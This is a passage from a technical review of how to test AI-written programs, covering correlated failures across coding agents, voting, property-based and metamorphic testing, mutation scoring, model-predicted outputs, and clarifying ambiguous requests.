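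The reported counts are consistent with 18 versions failing on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on the remaining 10. The 18 came from different agents and included programs in all three languages, so a tester who compared a Rust version with a Python one could easily have chosen two with the same fault.

Most of the shared failures came from a single geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program checks this by finding the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many versions instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle over 90 degrees, in which case the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has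 a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle returns the wrong answer.

A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests were unlikely to catch it.

Ron and colleagues' own analysis doesn't really support their conclusion that most of the errors stem from weaknesses in the specification. They found an ambiguity in how to measure angles, which affected two conditions, but they classify the circumcircle mistake as an implementation error. Knight and Leveson likewise thought none of their students' shared faults came from an ambiguous specification. This makes the results more worrying for testers, because clarifying the request wouldn't necessarily prevent a mistake that many models make in carrying it out.

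### How much voting helped the agents

Ron and colleagues also formed every group of three from the 48 versions and used voting to combine the outputs in each group. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. They present this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One version, with 10,469 failures, contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the single-version average. Without it, that average would be about 173, and the pattern of shared failures implies an average of about 123 for groups of three. Voting would then remove about 29% of failures instead of 66%.

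The vote mainly protected against an unusually bad version. No group failed more than 419 times, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. But about 31% of groups contained two of the 18 versions with the shared fault, and in those groups the two outvoted the third version on all 419 inputs.

The experiment used one problem and one program per configuration, and another run could give different results. The specification has also been public for decades, so some models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training.

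### Changing the model, language or prompt

A larger study shows which kinds of variety help. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 competition problems to 12 models. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, using five languages and three kinds of prompt: a direct request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution.

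The team excluded problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences between programs. They also discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each problem, they ran the remaining programs on 10 ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

For each pair of imperfect programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected overlap is F₁F₂/T. For example, two programs that each fail 3 of 10 tests should share about one failure. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases.

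The calculation treats all tests as equally difficult, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. Some of the excess therefore reflects hard tests rather than any special similarity between two programs. But this distinction hardly matters to someone relying on a comparison, because Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that variation in difficulty alone can cause the shared failures.

To measure the practical effect, the team simulated majority votes among three or five programs and calculated what they call redundancy effectiveness:

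effectiveness = (group's reliability − members' average reliability) / (reliability if failures were independent − members' average reliability)

A value of 1 means that voting achieved the full gain it would have if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it achieved no gain. The table compares groups whose programs shared a model, language or prompt with groups that mixed them.

| What the group has in common or mixes | 3 programs, same | 3 programs, mixed | 5 programs, same | 5 programs, mixed |
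|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Across all groups, effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so the two extra programs captured hardly any more of the available gain. Changing the model made by far the most difference. Changing the prompt made very little, and even asking for an unconventional solution usually left the pattern of failures much the same.

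The reported reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.91 for five. The 0.88 is hard to interpret because the paper defines reliability as the chance of passing every test, yet its counts suggest that only about 68% of the retained programs did so. The differences between the table's rows are probably more trustworthy than the overall level.

The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 in groups of five, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and no combination of models beat the best single model. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this is the drawback of mixing methods, since the variety may not make up for the weaker partner's extra mistakes.

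Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 imperfect programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, yet most made the same basic mistake of using a grid's overall dimensions instead of how its values were arranged. The team calls this an illusion of diversity. The different patterns are still useful for differential testing, because two programs that share a misconception can expose each other's errors if it makes them fail on different inputs.

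The study didn't include the largest models available at the time, and stronger models tended to have more distinctive failures. But programs from the same strong model still failed together, and the gap between same-model and mixed-model pairs grew on edge cases. Several samples from one model therefore help a tester least on the inputs most likely to cause failures.

### Which errors a comparison misses

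Differential testing misses a shared failure only if the wrong outputs match. In both experiments on the anti-missile program, the counts include every input on which two versions fail, whether or not they return the same values, so the counts are an upper limit on the shared failures a comparison would miss. Two wrong programs often return different numbers when the output is numerical, but they always return the same answer when the output is a single yes or no.

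The circumcircle mistake is close to the worst case for differential testing. The program derives its remaining values from the 15 conditions by fixed rules, so if two versions get the same conditions wrong and everything else right, all 241 values match.

Comparing versions can still be useful when their failures are strongly dependent. Based on the counts in the 1986 experiment, when one randomly chosen version failed on an input, a second also failed only about 2% of the time, so comparing the two would have exposed at least 98% of failures. In the 2026 experiment, the second version also failed about 15% of the time, or about 30% excluding the version with 10,469 failures. One programming problem is not enough to tell whether AI-written versions generally share more failures than human-written ones, but these figures give no reason to assume that they share fewer.

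A tester looking for bugs needs only one input that exposes each fault, so it matters most whether the other versions contain the same fault. Suppose the tester compares one of the 18 versions that failed on the same 419 inputs with another of the 48, chosen at random. The second version has a 36% chance of also being one of the 18, and the comparison may then reveal nothing.

More versions help much more in differential testing than in a vote, because a single version without the mistake is enough to reveal a difference, while a vote needs most of the versions to be right. If the tester compares the faulty version with four others, there is only about a 1% chance that all four belong to the same 18, but about a 46% chance that a majority of the five do.

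These odds depend on drawing from 23 models whose accepted programs mostly didn't contain the mistake. A tester who samples one model ten times may get the same fault in all ten. It therefore makes sense to sample different models before taking more samples from one, and to try the other languages and rephrased prompts later. If every available model makes the mistake, the tester needs a check that doesn't depend on another version being right.

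## Checking a single program with properties, relations and predicted outputs

A tester can also check one program on its own, which can expose a mistake that every version shares. They can check properties of the program's outputs, compare its outputs on related inputs, or have a language model read the request and predict the output. The property, relation or prediction has to fit the request, and testers increasingly have a language model choose it.

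### Testing properties on random inputs

Property-based testing became popular through QuickCheck, a Haskell tool that Claessen and Hughes introduced in 2000. The tester writes a property once, as a short piece of code. The tool then generates random inputs, runs the program on each one and checks the property. Virtually every major language now has several competing tools of this kind, according to *Designing Effective Property-Based Testing Frameworks* (Keles, 2026). The Python tool Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default and shrinks any input on which the property fails.

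Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as an approximate check of this statement:

for every input x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the program, pre is the condition that makes an input valid, and P is the property. The check is approximate because the tool tries only some inputs. It can raise false alarms if the tester writes a pre that allows inputs the request excludes, or a P that requires something the request doesn't.

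For a sorting program, an obvious property to check is that the output is in order. Naziri and colleagues point out that a program that loses some of the numbers still passes this check. The tester can add a second property, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For a list of whole numbers, only one output meets both properties, so together they reject every wrong output.

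Few tasks have such a convenient pair, but the middle-value program comes close. The stricter property requires at least half the numbers to be no larger than the result and at least half to be no smaller, and only one output satisfies this for a list of odd length.

A good property reveals a fault only if the test inputs trigger it. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark PBT-Bench by inserting 365 bugs into Python libraries, designed so that a tool's default random inputs almost never trigger them. An AI agent therefore has to work out both the property and a suitable input generator from the documentation.

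### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing, proposed by the computer scientist T. Y. Chen, checks whether a program's outputs on two or more related inputs satisfy a known condition. *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of the sine function, for which sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still run the program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2. If the two outputs differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong. If they match, both could still be wrong, since a program that always returned 0.5 would also pass.

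The choice of relation matters a great deal. The table shows how the three middle-value programs do on four candidate checks.

| Check | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result lies between the smallest and largest number | passes | passes | passes |
| Adding 5 to every number adds 5 to the result | passes | passes | passes |
| Reordering the list changes nothing | passes | passes | fails |
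| Changing the sign of every number changes the sign of the result | passes | fails | passes |

Version C returns the number in the middle position. For [3, 1, 2] it returns 1, and for [8, 6, 7] it returns 6, which is 5 more. C passes this check on every list, because adding 5 to each number doesn't change its position. Reordering the first list exposes the bug, since C returns 3 for [1, 3, 2]. A random shuffle of three different numbers changes the middle one two thirds of the time, so ten shuffles of a list would miss the bug only about once in 59,000 attempts.

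The sign check is worse than useless here, because it accepts C and rejects B, a program the user might be happy with. For [1, 2, 3, 10], B returns the lower middle number, 2. With the signs changed, B returns −3, but the check expects −2. The relation holds for the averaging convention, and someone with that convention in mind could easily write it without noticing that it settles the even-length case.

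Relations are most useful when a program has no single right output. Naziri and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run language models for many users at once. Nobody can say in advance exactly what a model should answer, but a test can check that the answer to one request stays the same when the program is handling other requests at the same time.

Finding a relation for an arbitrary program is hard, so Wang and Zhu apply the idea to the model's prompts instead. Their relation is that prompts with the same meaning should produce programs with the same behaviour:

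1. GPT-4 writes the target program from the original request.
2. It paraphrases the request several times and writes a program for each paraphrase.
3. A coverage-guided fuzzer generates 20 inputs for the target program.
4. The method rejects the target if more than half of the other programs differ from it on at least one input.

GPT-4 wrote one program for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, and 24 were wrong. With five paraphrases, the method caught 18 of the wrong programs (75%) but also rejected 12 of the 140 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 8.6%. With three paraphrases, it caught 14 wrong programs and had a false alarm rate of 6.5%. With seven, it caught no more wrong programs than with five, and the false alarm rate rose to 11.4%.

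The method really compares several programs, so it can miss mistakes they share. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that paraphrasing the prompt does little to prevent these shared mistakes.

Of the 30 programs that Wang and Zhu's method rejected, 18 (60%) really were wrong. For a better model this share would be lower, even if the check worked equally well. Suppose a proportion w of programs is wrong, the check catches a proportion d of those, and it rejects a proportion a of the correct ones. Then

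share of rejections that are real = wd / (wd + (1 − w)a)

With d = 0.75 and a = 0.086, the share is 60% when 15% of programs are wrong, but only about 15% when 2% are. A false alarm rate that is tolerable with a weak model can therefore be very annoying with a strong one.

### Measuring a set of properties with mutants

A tester who has written three properties can't tell from a passing program whether they are strict enough. One way to find out is to break the program on purpose. The tester makes mutants, copies with one small change each, and runs the same checks on them. A mutant that fails a check is "killed". The mutation score is

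killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants)

The score leaves out equivalent mutants, which return the same output as the original for every input. For example, a version of A that sorts the list in descending order is equivalent to A.

Here are three other mutants of version A and the first three checks from above:

| Change to version A | Between smallest and largest | Adding 5 | Reordering |
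|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't sort the list (version C) | passes | passes | fails |
| Adds the two middle numbers but doesn't halve the sum | fails | fails | passes |
| Sorts the list but returns the last number | passes | passes | passes |

The first two checks kill one of the three mutants, and adding the reordering check kills a second. The surviving mutant returns the largest number in the list, so the missing property must involve the result being in the middle. Requiring half the numbers to be on each side of the result kills this mutant and raises the score to 100%.

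Even then the checks aren't complete. A program that weighted the two middle numbers 10% and 90% would pass all four. The mutation score covers only the mistakes that the tester thought to introduce.

With an informal specification, a surviving mutant might also be an acceptable program. If the tester changes A to return the lower middle number instead of the average, the result is version B, which passes every check. Whether that is a weakness in the checks depends on what the user wants.

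*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) used mutants to score tests that models wrote for 40 Python library functions. Each mutant violated a particular property, so the score showed which documented properties the tests checked. The best model, GPT-4, wrote correct tests for 21% of the documented properties. GPT-4 is old, and newer models probably do much better.

A more demanding approach uses a model to find gaps in a property. *Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROBE, a system that has a model write wrong programs that still satisfy the property, then uses those programs to strengthen it. The resulting tests found 45 previously unknown bugs, and developers have merged fixes for 32 of them.

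Small changes like these imitate mistakes that human programmers make, and language models may make different ones. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) selected model-written tests in three ways and measured how many faults in AI-written programs their inputs would trigger. Tests chosen to kill as many mutants as possible triggered 32% of the faults on average, compared with 33% for tests chosen to run every statement and 39% for tests chosen to take every branch. These were unusually hard faults, but killing mutants gave no clear advantage. A mutation score is therefore useful mainly when it is low, because that shows the properties are too weak.

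### Properties that a language model writes

If a language model writes the properties too, a failed check can mean that the program is wrong or that the property is.

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues used their method, X-PBT, to run property-based tests written by a model on programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. The programs had already passed unit tests, which check fixed inputs against fixed outputs, from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP+. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed the property-based tests, depending on the model and benchmark. Among the MBPP+ programs that had also passed a private set of tests, 3.6% to 7.4% still failed a property.

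The team checked in two ways whether these failures were real. First, they had different models write the properties for the same programs, and the failure rates stayed similar. This rules out a model's bias about its own code as the cause. The properties could still be wrong, because several models could all write the same wrong property, just as several people might write the sign check for the middle value.

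Second, they inspected failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. The other 74% could come from mistakes in the AI-written program alone or in the property, and neither figure separates the two. So the 2.8% to 15.3% is better read as the share of programs worth rechecking than as an error rate.

Naziri and colleagues measured how often the properties were wrong, but they tested ten established programs, such as the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, rather than new AI-written ones. They used Agentic-PBT, a set of instructions for a coding agent that Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues described in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025). The agent reads a program's code and documentation, proposes properties, and writes and runs the tests. For each failure, it checks whether the failure repeats, whether a caller could really supply that input, and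 whether the program was ever claimed to have the property. If these checks suggest a false alarm, the agent revises the test.

Even after this filtering, most of the failures were false alarms. Using Claude Opus 5, Agentic-PBT produced 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 30 and found 9 real violations (30%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 48%). An older tool called Proptest-AI, which works from the documentation and never runs its own tests, had 4 real violations in a sample of 30. The samples are too small to show that Agentic-PBT is more precise.

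The share of real bugs was higher in the original study, at 28 of 50 alarms, but Maaz and colleagues drew that sample from the 80% of alarms that a language model had ranked as most convincing. The formula above partly explains the low share in both studies. Mature programs are right on nearly every input, so even a few wrong properties outnumber the bugs. Programs newly written by AI have more mistakes, so a larger share of their alarms should be real bugs.

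The failures were still useful once people had sorted through them. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by others. The developers have confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected 3, and the rest await a reply. Most of the bugs produced wrong results, which testing only for crashes would have missed.

Missing properties are harder to notice because they cause no test failures. According to *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), the properties extracted for two older benchmarks left out 9% to 13% of the constraints.

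### Predicting the output from the request

The most direct check is to ask a language model what the program should return for a given input. If, given the request for a middle value, the model predicts 2 for [3, 1, 2], version C fails.

Predicting a program's exact output is harder than stating a property the output should have. It is easy to say that the median of 50 numbers should have half of them on each side, but working out the median by hand invites mistakes. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (2025) makes this argument for properties and warns that a model's predicted tests may share the flaws of the code it writes.

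In early experiments, the predicted outputs were unreliable. In *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT a program and its specification and asked for tests that would expose a defect. When the program failed one of these tests, the test itself was wrong 93.7% of the time. Over 90% of the wrong tests had an incorrect expected output, and the rest had an invalid input.

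Their own system, AID, has the model write an input generator and several repaired variants of the program instead of asking it for outputs. AID keeps only the variants that pass the existing tests. It then runs them and takes the expected output from the variants that disagree with the program, using the same voting rule as TrickCatcher. With two variants, 70% to 85% of its failing tests correctly identified a defect, depending on the dataset, compared with 26% to 54% for the best competing method. Running code avoids arithmetic mistakes, but the expected output again depends on comparing versions of the program.

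Models have improved a lot since then, but they still write tests with wrong expectations. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4, write tests for 895 functions. Only 72.1% of the 14,320 results were usable. Of the rest, some didn't run, some contained a check that could never fail, and some checked for values that the reference implementation doesn't return.

Even a small error rate per prediction can make the tests reject many correct programs, because one wrong prediction is enough to reject a program. If each prediction has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a set of 20 tests will reject a correct program 64% of the time.

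### What the tester knows about the request

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) tested how much predictions improve when the requirements are in writing. For each of eight small tasks, such as computing a median, they wrote a short request, a list of detailed rules, and a hidden set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Two Claude models wrote 48 programs from the requests alone, and 30 of them were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for each program without seeing its code. The conditions differed only in the tester's prompt and, in one case, the number of tests.

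| What the tester received | Wrong programs caught | Wrong expected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 | 0 of 228 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 of 30 | 1 of 456 |
| The request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 | 3 of 228 |
| The request and the list of rules | 30 of 30 | 1 of 228 |

Testers caught more wrong programs because they had the rules, and the format of the rules hardly mattered. A tester who got them as an ordinary paragraph caught 27 of the 30 wrong programs. A tester who had to plan the tests carefully but never saw the rules caught 2.

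Haeri and Ghelichi also had the model write properties from the request alone and check them on random inputs. This caught 28 of the 30, far more than predicted outputs did with the same information. But 2 of the 15 sets of properties rejected the correct reference program because they required an error for the Roman numeral IIII, which the rules allow as a way to write four.

The false alarm rate was much higher on three trickier tasks. When told to test edge cases for naming spreadsheet columns, the model included column number 0 in all three attempts and expected an error each time, but the reference returns an empty string. Only 3 of its 36 expected outputs were wrong, but they caused it to reject correct code in 33% of the checks. The rate was 68% on functions from Python's standard library and 100% on a set of tools for comparing version numbers. With the rules, it was 0% on all three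 tasks.

These results are weaker evidence for AI-written tests than they appear. Two language models wrote the programs without seeing the rules, so the programs counted as wrong had often broken a requirement the models were never given. For example, one task was to limit a number to a range, and a rule covered what to do if the lower limit was above the upper one. Somebody who knew that rule could have put it in the request. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of writing requirements down than of how to test a program when nobody has done so. For an ordinary request, the relevant rows are the ones without rules, where the best set of predicted outputs missed 12 of 30 wrong programs.

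The tester also inherits any gap or mistake in the rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tester caught 6 wrong programs instead of 30. When they added a false rule, it still caught all 30, but 15 of its 87 expected outputs were wrong.

### Triggering a fault without noticing it

Hamidi and colleagues studied much harder faults. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 programs for four benchmarks. Half of the prompts were the originals, and half were deliberately vague or incomplete versions. They compared each program with the benchmark's reference solution and found 73,785 that behaved differently. They dropped every fault that at least a quarter of the tests triggered, then kept the hardest one per task for each model, which left 6,066 faults.

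They distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program return something different from the reference. It detects the fault if the program's output also differs from the output the test expects. For example, running version C on [3, 1, 2] triggers the missing-sort fault, but a test that expects 1 doesn't detect it, because C also returns 1.

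Model-written tests triggered between 32% and 62% of the faults, depending on the benchmark, but detected only 3% to 8%, partly because a model that sees faulty code tends to treat the code's behaviour as intended. So the team kept the inputs that triggered faults and had a model write new expected outputs from the task description alone.

With these corrected suites, the fault detection rate was highest for programs by GPT-5 mini on the benchmark BigCodeBench, where it rose from 1% to 28.6%, although the inputs had triggered 77% of the faults. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the rate rose by about 6.6 percentage points, from about 2%.

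The size of that gain is uncertain. It appeared only in the suites selected by mutation score; in those selected by coverage, the detection rates were identical before and after correction. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the correction changing only the expected outputs, but detection depends on those outputs, so some rates should have changed. They also count a fault as detected whenever the expected output differs from the program's, even if the expected output is wrong too. They don't report how often the corrected tests would reject a correct program, so we can't tell how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

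The low rates come partly from the choice of faults. A program that a model wrote from a vague prompt may just follow a different reading from the reference. A second model that reads the description the same way will predict the "faulty" output, even if it makes no arithmetic mistakes.

Hamidi and colleagues conclude that people still have to check the expected outputs. A tester doesn't have to check all of them, though, and it makes sense to start with the inputs for which the prediction and the program disagree. It also makes sense to have a different model make the predictions without seeing the code, because a tester who checks only disagreements will miss any prediction that repeats the program's mistake.

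## Telling a bug from a gap in the specification

When a person finally inspects a difference between two programs, a bug is only one of four possible explanations:

| Cause | Example | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison is wrong | For [2, 2], version A prints 2.0 and version B prints 2 | The tester, or whoever uses the output |
| The input isn't allowed | For an empty list, one program crashes and another returns 0 | The user, or whoever supplies the inputs |
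| At least one program is wrong | For [3, 1, 2], version A returns 2 and version C returns 1 | Anyone who can point to the requirement that a program breaks |
| The request permits both outputs | For [1, 2, 3, 10], version A returns 2.5 and version B returns 2 | The user |

It makes sense to check the causes in this order, because the user's time is the most expensive part:

1. Check the comparison. If nobody who uses the output would care about the difference, loosen the comparison rule and drop it.
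2. Check the input. If the request excludes it, discard it. If the request leaves this open, ask the user once about the whole class of inputs, such as empty lists.
3. Look for words in the request that rule out one of the outputs. If there are any, the program that returned it is wrong.
4. If nothing in the request rules out either output, show both to the user.

A language model can do much of the third step, but it should have to quote the words it relies on. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions a coding agent should ask. The method treats a question as settled only if the model can cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other.

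The difference between A and B reaches the fourth step because the comparison is fair, the list is allowed, and the request doesn't settle which answer is right. The user may want the average, which makes B wrong from then on, or the lower number, which makes A wrong, or they may have no preference.

Some differences come from both a bug and a gap in the request. On [10, 1, 2, 3], B returns 2 and C returns 1.5. Neither convention gives 1.5, so the gap can't fully explain the difference.

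### Replacing the right output with a set

The rule that at least one of two programs with different outputs must be wrong assumes that each input x has one right output, f(x). To drop that assumption, let S(x) be the set of outputs the user would accept. A program is wrong on x if its output is not in S(x). Two different outputs can both be in S(x), so a difference proves an error only if S(x) has a single member.

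Valentin and colleagues' theorem, that the incoherence I is at most twice the error E, then needs an extra term. If two sampled programs differ, either at least one output is outside S(x), which has a probability of at most 2E, or both are inside it. Calling the probability of the second case G gives

I ≤ 2E + G, so E ≥ (I − G)/2

Suppose a system writes A and B equally often. On lists of four distinct numbers, its incoherence is 0.5. If the user accepts either convention, G is also 0.5 and the minimum error is 0, as it should be. If the user accepts only the average, G is 0 and the minimum error is 0.25. (The true error is 0.5.)

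A tester can measure I by running programs but can't measure G without knowing what the user would accept, so disagreement alone no longer guarantees any minimum error. A weaker rule still holds. If at most m outputs are acceptable for an input and the programs return d different ones, at least d − m of those outputs are wrong. For the median of an even-length list, the usual conventions are the average of the two middle numbers, the lower one and the upper one, so a fourth answer would have to be a mistake.

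The request itself can suggest candidates for S(x). In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a request ambiguous for code generation if two plausible interpretations give different outputs for some input. In one of their examples, a program must keep the strings that contain a given "pattern". For the pattern "a*" and the strings "aaa", "aa", "a" and "b", a program that looks for the exact characters "a*" returns nothing, while one that treats them as a regular expression, a notation for describing text, returns the first three strings.

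Somebody has to judge which interpretations are plausible, and that judgment can be wrong too. Another of their examples asks for "the product of the digits" of a number. For 3526, one listed interpretation gives 180, and the other gives 15 by multiplying only the odd digits, which hardly anyone would take the request to mean. Interpretations like this make S(x) too large, and a tester who uses them will accept wrong programs.

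Checking each output against the set of acceptable outputs also misses inconsistency across inputs. A median program that averages the two middle numbers of four-item lists but returns the lower one for six-item lists would pass every check, even though users wouldn't want that inconsistency. So the tester should also check that a single interpretation of the specification explains all of a program's outputs.

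### One-to-many testing

One-to-many testing accepts any output in the permitted set. The tester can list the acceptable outputs for each input, run one reference implementation per interpretation and accept a match with any of them, or write a checker that decides whether an output qualifies. For the middle value of [1, 2, 3, 10], using A and B as references would accept only 2.5 and 2, which is stricter than checking that half the numbers are on each side.

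One-to-many testing is less likely to fail a program for making a reasonable choice. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a task from the MBPP benchmark that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. An ordinary test marks the program as wrong, while a one-to-many test could accept both readings.

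References can easily make the set too narrow, though. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, built a benchmark in which each task leaves one decision open and has two reference programs, one for each choice. On eight of the 43 tasks that passed the initial checks, programs written without any instruction about the decision matched neither reference. In five of these tasks, a reference differed from the natural solution in an unrelated detail, such as the type of a number. In the other three, the programs took an approach neither reference covered. Mitsui repaired the five and removed the three.

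One-to-many testing also hides the choice from the user. Someone who wants the average may get version B, see that it passed every test, and never learn that it computes something else. The method works well for scoring models on a benchmark and for details the user doesn't care about, but in other cases the user should be told about the difference.

### Turning a difference into a question

Three systems from 2022 and 2023 established the main ways of asking users what they intended. TiCoder, introduced in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), shows the user a proposed test, such as one that expects the output 2.5 for the input [1, 2, 3, 10]. The user can approve the test, reject it or call it undefined, meaning the input isn't allowed. TiCoder then removes the programs that contradict the answer.

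To choose a test, TiCoder runs each one on all the candidate programs, counts how many pass and how many fail, and divides the smaller count by the larger. A test that every candidate passes scores 0, while a test that splits them evenly scores 1 and removes half of them whatever the user answers. The first version of TiCoder took an average of 1.7 questions on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval to propose a test that matched the intended behaviour.

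*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a user's answers help, using each benchmark's reference solution to simulate the user. On MBPP, the share of tasks that GPT-4-32k solved rose from 67.1% to 81.6% after one question and to 83.7% after five. When the simulated user also supplied the correct output for any test it rejected, the share reached 84.8% after one question.

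The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the results in its table average about 33 points, even with corrected outputs. The GPT-4 models gained 16 to 22 points. Some of the gain doesn't come from the user, because TiCoder also ranks the remaining programs by how many of the model's tests they pass, whereas the baseline is a single random sample.

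Invalid inputs can waste a question to the user. In a task to compute the proportion of zeros in a list, TiCoder's highest-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores a test, so it treated this one as a nearly even split. The reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the simulated user answered "undefined" and TiCoder couldn't remove any programs. Checking whether the input is valid before asking about the output would avoid this.

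*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) samples several programs and runs them on generated inputs. If the outputs differ, the model receives one program from each group that behaves alike, identifies why they differ, and writes questions in ordinary language, such as whether to sort in ascending or descending order. ClarifyGPT then adds the answers to the request and generates a new program.

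ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP problems and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. With answers from ten participants, GPT-4's success rate rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. That is about 400 questions for 42 more solved problems, or nine to ten questions for each. The participants' questionnaires included test cases with the expected outputs, an advantage real users rarely have. Users who did have such examples could give them to the model directly.

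GuardRails (Pawagi and Kumar, 2023) shows the user an input and leaves the output blank. It starts with ten or so programs suggested by GitHub Copilot and adds mutants of each one. It discards the original programs that fail the user's examples, then searches for inputs on which any two remaining programs differ. For a function that returns the first non-zero value in a list, it found the empty list and a list containing only NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programmers easily overlook.

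On 15 functions with known ambiguities, GuardRails found 69% of the ambiguous kinds of input when it had only the function's name and data types, and 93% when it also had a description and several examples. Copilot's chat feature found 49% and 68%. These are the best of five runs for each tool. Pawagi and Kumar did not measure how many questions a user would face or whether the answers improved the code. The mutants could add many useless questions, since a deliberate mistake in a program can produce a difference that no reading of the request would explain.

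### Gaps that cause no difference

All three systems can ask a useful question only when the programs differ. Richter and Papadakis found that programs sampled from a model often share the same wrong behaviour. Every sampled program behaved alike and failed the benchmark's tests on about 3% of HumanEval tasks, over 10% of MBPP tasks and 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. When they made the task descriptions vaguer, the rate rose by a factor of up to 5.5.

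They describe these cases as wrong interpretations, but their measure can't distinguish a misreading from an ordinary bug that every sample shares. The 32% for LiveCodeBench probably includes many shared bugs, because that benchmark's problems are hard. The increase after they made the descriptions vaguer is better evidence that gaps in a request can go unnoticed.

Asking clarifying questions can make this worse. According to Mitsui, Richter and Papadakis found that after one round of questions, the share of tasks with consistent but wrong programs reached 37% to 77% on the vaguer versions of MBPP. A likely reason is that the questions covered only the differences that appeared among the samples, so the answers made the programs agree without settling the point that mattered.

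Comparing programs from different models should help reveal ambiguities in the specification. Mitsui cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that two programs for an ambiguous request differed on 28% of inputs when one model wrote both, and on 57% when different models did. Some of those extra differences will be bugs, so the tester will also have more differences to sort.

Two methods from October 2026 deliberately produce programs that behave differently. Mitsui has a model list the points a request leaves open and write two throwaway programs for each point, one for each choice. The method keeps an input only if the two programs give different results on it. For a request to compute the volume of a sphere, the user would see that a radius of −2 gives an error in one program and −33.51 in the other, and would pick the result they want. Mitsui calls the stored choice a decision pin and uses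 it both as an instruction to the model and as a test of the finished program.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that separated the two reference programs on 37 of 40 tasks. The input was usable and isolated the intended decision on 34 of those tasks for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 for GPT-5.5. On one task, the input separated the programs only because one of them had a bug, which looked like a gap in the specification.

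Such a deliberate search seems necessary because ordinary AI-written tests often miss the open decision. Three models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could distinguish the two choices. Listing every open point, however, produces too many questions. When Mitsui asked a model to review ten of the requests three times each, the model named the relevant decision every time, but it listed a median of seven points per review.

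Fang and colleagues' CONTRA is designed to ask fewer questions. A model generates questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer return it. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on at least one input.

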